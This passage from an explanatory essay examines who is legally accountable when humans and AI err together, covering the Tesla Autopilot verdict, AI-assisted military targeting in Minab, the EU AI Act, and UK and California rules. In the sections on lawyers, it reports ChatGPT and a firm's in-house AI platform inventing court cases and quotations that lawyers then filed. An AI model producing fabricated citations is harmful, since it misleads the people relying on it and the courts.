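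Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers, see far more evidence than fits in a paragraph, and have to reach a decision together. If 73 percent of individuals favour an injured patient, twelve people picked at random would all favour the patient at first only about 2 percent of the time. Where a verdict has to be unanimous, most cases would therefore depend on the jurors' discussion, which these experiments did not test.

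## Who has been held accountable in law

Jurors can act on their sympathies only within the rules a court gives them. Those rules determine whom a victim can sue, what the victim has to prove, and whether one party's fault reduces what another must pay. They differ so much between branches of law that one joint error ended with an operator on probation in Arizona, while another left a carmaker owing $243 million in Florida.

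### Rules for shifting a loss

Negligence is the usual starting point. A person or company is liable if they owed the victim a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to meet it. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so someone who did their best can still be negligent.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, however well it chose and supervised them. Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all due care. When the complaint is about a product's design, though, product liability is close to negligence, because courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was reasonable.

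Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, trace these rules to three grounds for holding someone liable: fault, the ability to prevent the harm, and benefit from the activity. Few laws rely openly on the third. Custers et al. expect this ground to matter more as machines become more autonomous, since a company may be unable to foresee or prevent a particular error but still profit from the machine that made it.

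When several parties contributed to a harm, American juries usually assign each a percentage of the fault. This rule, called comparative fault, puts the fixed-total view of responsibility into law. How much each party can be made to pay depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one party, which must then seek the others' shares from them. Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability, so each party generally owes only its own share, and the victim loses any share that goes unpaid.

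### A driver, a dropped phone and Autopilot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. It would have limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

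The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot showed a visual alert and switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. About a minute earlier, the car had shown McGee a message that its cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

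McGee's own part was much clearer. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. He knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, although he also testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. In three months of ownership, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

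Tesla had recorded this behaviour without significantly restricting McGee's use of the system. According to its manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. After investigating an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention, but Tesla did not respond. Tesla had also broadcast a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

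The victims' side argued that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million (Reuters, 2025), so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judgment therefore did not order anyone to pay his share, about $86 million. The victims have whatever he paid in the settlement, and the punitive damages would more than cover the rest. However, the punitive damages are also the part of the award most vulnerable on appeal.

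The jurors divided responsibility for one crash between McGee and Tesla, and their punitive award also reflects how they judged Tesla's conduct. They had no opportunity to punish McGee, so the verdict provides no basis for comparing the two or for concluding that the jurors thought him twice as blameworthy as Tesla.

The outcome also depended on who was hurt. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had died and his family had sued, the same percentages of fault would have left them with nothing in most states, where people who are mainly at fault can't recover damages. The same defect can therefore lead to a large damages award or none, so a carmaker that thinks only about lawsuits has more reason to protect bystanders than its own customers.

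In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. Tesla (2025) had argued in the trial court that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and no car in 2019 could have prevented it.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Both tests measure the product against what was technically possible when it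 was made.

The victims' side said the car lacked three things: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the third would have made cars brake for phantom threats, the same worry that led Uber's engineers to delay braking. This reply is good on braking but weaker on the other two, because Tesla's manual already said which roads were unsuitable and its cars were already counting strikeouts.

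Tesla has a better argument on causation. One of the victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and that blocking it on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Another thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have suspended him from using Autopilot that day, but admitted she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* raises the old question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. When a product needs a person to supervise it, inattention is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse.

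The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be about $128 million if Tesla's share of the compensatory award stands. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

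### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Courts have found it much easier to hold lawyers accountable for filing cases that an AI made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline in New York over an injury from a metal serving cart. Steven Schwartz, one of his lawyers, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions and quotations from them. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the cases. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers are responsible for checking what they file. He especially criticized them for standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers said they could not find them.

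He applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which whoever signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The signatory can't pass that duty to a colleague, let alone a program. A lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry and was still deceived would have a defence, so this is not liability without fault. But a reasonable inquiry includes at least reading the cases one cites, so the defence almost never works for invented citations.

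Using a tool supplied by his own firm did little to protect a lawyer in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case about a hoverboard fire. Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan asked the firm's in-house AI platform to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. In February 2025, the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two other lawyers whose signatures were on the motion had not read it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each.

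The firm built a platform that could invent cases and gave it to busy lawyers, so its role was much like that of the welfare office and its software supplier combined. The court nevertheless fined only the three individuals. Rule 11 normally lets a court hold a lawyer's firm jointly responsible too, as the New York judge did.

Even so, these lawyers were not moral crumple zones. They could look up each citation in minutes, in a database that did not depend on the AI, and they did not have to keep pace with a machine. They had the control and knowledge that a welfare officer with 30 seconds for each claim lacks. A rule that makes the signatory responsible for everything is fair when checking is this easy, but it would be much less fair to a doctor who had to sign a diagnosis she could not check.

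Other overseers may miss the error too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. It ordered him to pay the court $10,000 but refused to award anything to the opposing lawyers, partly because they had not noticed the fabrications either. Their client had still paid them to answer the brief. Such sanctions are meant mainly to deter, so anyone who loses money through an invented citation may need to bring a separate claim.

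### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

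The software's role is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. It is not public whether the software proposed the school as a target, assigned it a priority, or only displayed a target that people had already chosen.

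The role people played is no clearer. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have been working at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If the software proposed the school from old data and an officer approved it without checking, this was a joint error. If analysts had put the school on a list and the software only passed it on, the mistake was mostly human. In either case, the organisation may turn out to have played the largest part, because somebody decided how old the intelligence could be and how warnings would be handled.

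So far the victims and their families have borne the consequences, and American law gives them little prospect of compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against the US government, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or that arise abroad. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeal court dismissed claims against both the government and the companies that had helped to build the Aegis air defence system. Families had sued after the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of care to people targeted in combat, and that this also protected the suppliers.

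In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Governments can make such payments after a mistaken strike, but victims can't insist on them.

Criminal punishment is also unlikely if the strike was an honest mistake, because war crimes generally require more than carelessness. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime. The families in Minab may not even get an explanation unless the Pentagon publishes its findings.

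### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

These cases all concern what a court or an army does after the harm. The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. They cover non-military systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit.

| What the Act requires | Who must do it |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Provider (Article 14) |
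| Enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it | Provider (Article 14) |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer (Article 26) |
| Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious risks and keep its logs | Deployer (Article 26) |

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt the police where this requirement would be disproportionate. The Act places none of these duties on the overseer personally. It treats poor oversight as somebody else's failure to equip her, which is closer to Green's view of responsibility than to the Detroit police chief's.

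The duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Most companies now have until December 2027, according to *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). The European Commission's proposal for the delay set a deadline of August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), examine who must address it. The Act puts the duty on the provider, who must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the bias. But an overseer's tendency to follow a machine also depends on her workload, her training and what happens to people who disagree with it, all of which the deployer controls. Article 26 requires the deployer to train and support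 her, but does not specify that this must counter automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness of automation bias is the right goal. Training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from it. A provider could print a warning on every screen and argue that it had met its duty, whatever overseers then did. A breach would also be hard to prove after a single bad decision, because following a wrong recommendation is not always bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and they question whether the Act should have regulated the risk itself instead of people's awareness of it.

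Their criticism seems right, but regulators could partly address it within the Act. "Support" and "authority" are broad words, and a regulator could reasonably hold that an officer with 30 seconds for each claim has neither. That would address the cause of her errors more directly than another warning. McClune thinks that organisations penalise the people who use their power to override. If so, formal authority alone would not satisfy a serious reading of Article 26.

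Chiodo and colleagues object that Article 14 takes too little account of how different oversight arrangements work. They also argue that any arrangement involves a trade-off between how easily it can be explained and how clearly responsibility can be attributed. Lawmakers who demand both may therefore get less of each than they expect.

A company that breaches Article 14 or 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not go to the person who was wrongly refused a loan, so she has to seek compensation elsewhere.

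### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, software, including AI, is a product, so the company that develops an AI system can be strictly liable for injuries its defects cause. The company also remains liable for defects that arise from its later updates, or from what the system learns after release while still under the company's control.

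Victims often can't prove what went wrong inside such a system, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a provider that made its system impossible to oversee may therefore be more likely to lose a claim for damages, as well as having to pay a fine.

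Under the directive, unlike in Florida, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Only the victim's own fault can reduce it. If a court in an EU country decided a case like Benavides under the new rules and found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, not a third of it, and could then try to recover some of it from the driver. European courts would probably put the losses far below $129 million and would seldom add punitive damages, so the victims might still receive less money than in Florida. But the victims would not bear the risk that the driver couldn't pay.

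The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. It does not cover a wrongly refused benefit, a lost job or discrimination as such, so it would not help the welfare claimant or April, the rejected applicant. It also does not apply to a deployer that gave its overseers too little time, unless the deployer counts as the manufacturer, for example because it substantially modified the system.

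In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have partly filled this gap by making fault-based claims against deployers and providers easier to prove. If a victim showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of a careless deployer therefore still depend on national negligence law, which differs across the 27 member states, and most will have to prove causation themselves.

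### Protecting the person or denying the excuse

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible by changing who counts as the driver. Once the government has authorised a car as able to drive itself safely and legally, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The company behind the car, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how it drives, and can commit a crime by hiding safety information. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victims of a self-driving car, then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

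The user-in-charge still has some duties. She must be fit to drive, and if the car signals her to take over, she loses her protection after a set period. The car must give her enough time to respond and be able to stay safe if she does not. The alert Vasquez got could not have met that standard.

However, the Act would not have protected Vasquez, whose test vehicle needed constant supervision, or McGee, who was using a driver-assistance system. The British approach avoids joint errors by requiring a car to drive well enough to need no overseer, but it leaves the law much the same for people who are still supposed to watch. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it can't. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

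Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law directly addresses Matthias and Sparrow's worry about responsibility gaps.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but the victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. Defendants can also argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was also at fault. A software company can therefore still blame the overseer, and AB 316 may make that more tempting. The overseer, who "used" the AI, can't blame it either, although she can still show that she acted reasonably.

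The UK Act stops a company from avoiding responsibility by blaming the person in the seat, while California's AB 316 stops people from blaming the machine. For joint errors, the UK Act does more where it applies, because it names in advance an organisation that has to answer for them. But it is practical only for machines that a regulator can test and authorise, such as cars. AB 316 applies to everything from chatbots to surgical robots, but it settles much less about who is responsible.

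### Victims who remain uncompensated

Custers and colleagues define a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility. A loss that nobody has to pay for is therefore not always a gap. They give the example of a person struck by lightning, whom most people would not expect anyone to compensate. They distinguish four types of liability gap. Each type can arise from a joint error.

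| Type of gap | Example | Why the victim may go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | A radiologist reasonably trusts a well-tested AI that misses a tumour | Nobody was careless, and one rare error may not make the AI defective |
| The wrong party is liable | A court blames a hurried overseer but not those who set her pace | She has no money or insurance |
| Several parties are liable | A carmaker and a distracted driver both contribute to a death | Each blames the other, and one never pays its share |
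| Several legal regimes compete | A foreign army kills civilians with a contractor's software | Each defendant relies on the rules that protect it |

The first type is the legal counterpart of the responsibility gap. Custers and colleagues illustrate it with an autonomous drone that crashes to avoid a passenger plane and injures someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the drone did what its maker designed it to do. They think the crash differs from a lightning strike because somebody chose to fly the drone. Making the insurer pay first, as Britain does for self-driving cars, could close the gap without blaming anyone.

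Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for its employee's negligence, often prevents the second type from leaving the victim uncompensated. But it generally does not cover independent contractors. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software. If such a contractor misses an error, the victim may have a good claim against the contractor but a much harder one against the company that arranged the work. She could still sue the company for its own carelessness, for example in setting the workload, but she would need evidence that only the company has.

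In the Benavides case, the jury held Tesla liable, but the third type still left $86 million of the loss outside the judgment. A state could close this gap by restoring joint and several liability, under which a defendant that is 33 percent responsible may have to pay for the whole loss. Companies consider that unfair, and it is, to the extent that they can't recover the rest. But if someone has to bear the risk that a driver is insolvent, a carmaker can insure against it more easily than bystanders can.

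Minab fits the fourth type. The government can rely on its immunity for combat and its suppliers on the same reasoning, and an Iranian court would have trouble enforcing a judgment against either. A milder version can arise with civilian systems when a provider complies with the law of the country where it built the software but the victim lives in another.

Custers and colleagues propose to replace these gaps with overlapping liability. A court could presume that everyone involved in developing, deploying and using a system is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. It could also recognise partial duties. Someone who could not fix a problem might still have had a duty to report it, and would be liable only for failing to do so. Such a duty would fit an overseer who knew that the pace was unsafe and said nothing.

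They accept that their proposal might discourage innovation and would need courts to work out the details. It could also hurt overseers, because a presumption against everyone involved would require the welfare officer to prove her innocence against a software company with far better lawyers. A safer version would apply the presumption only to organisations and require the victim to prove any individual's fault.
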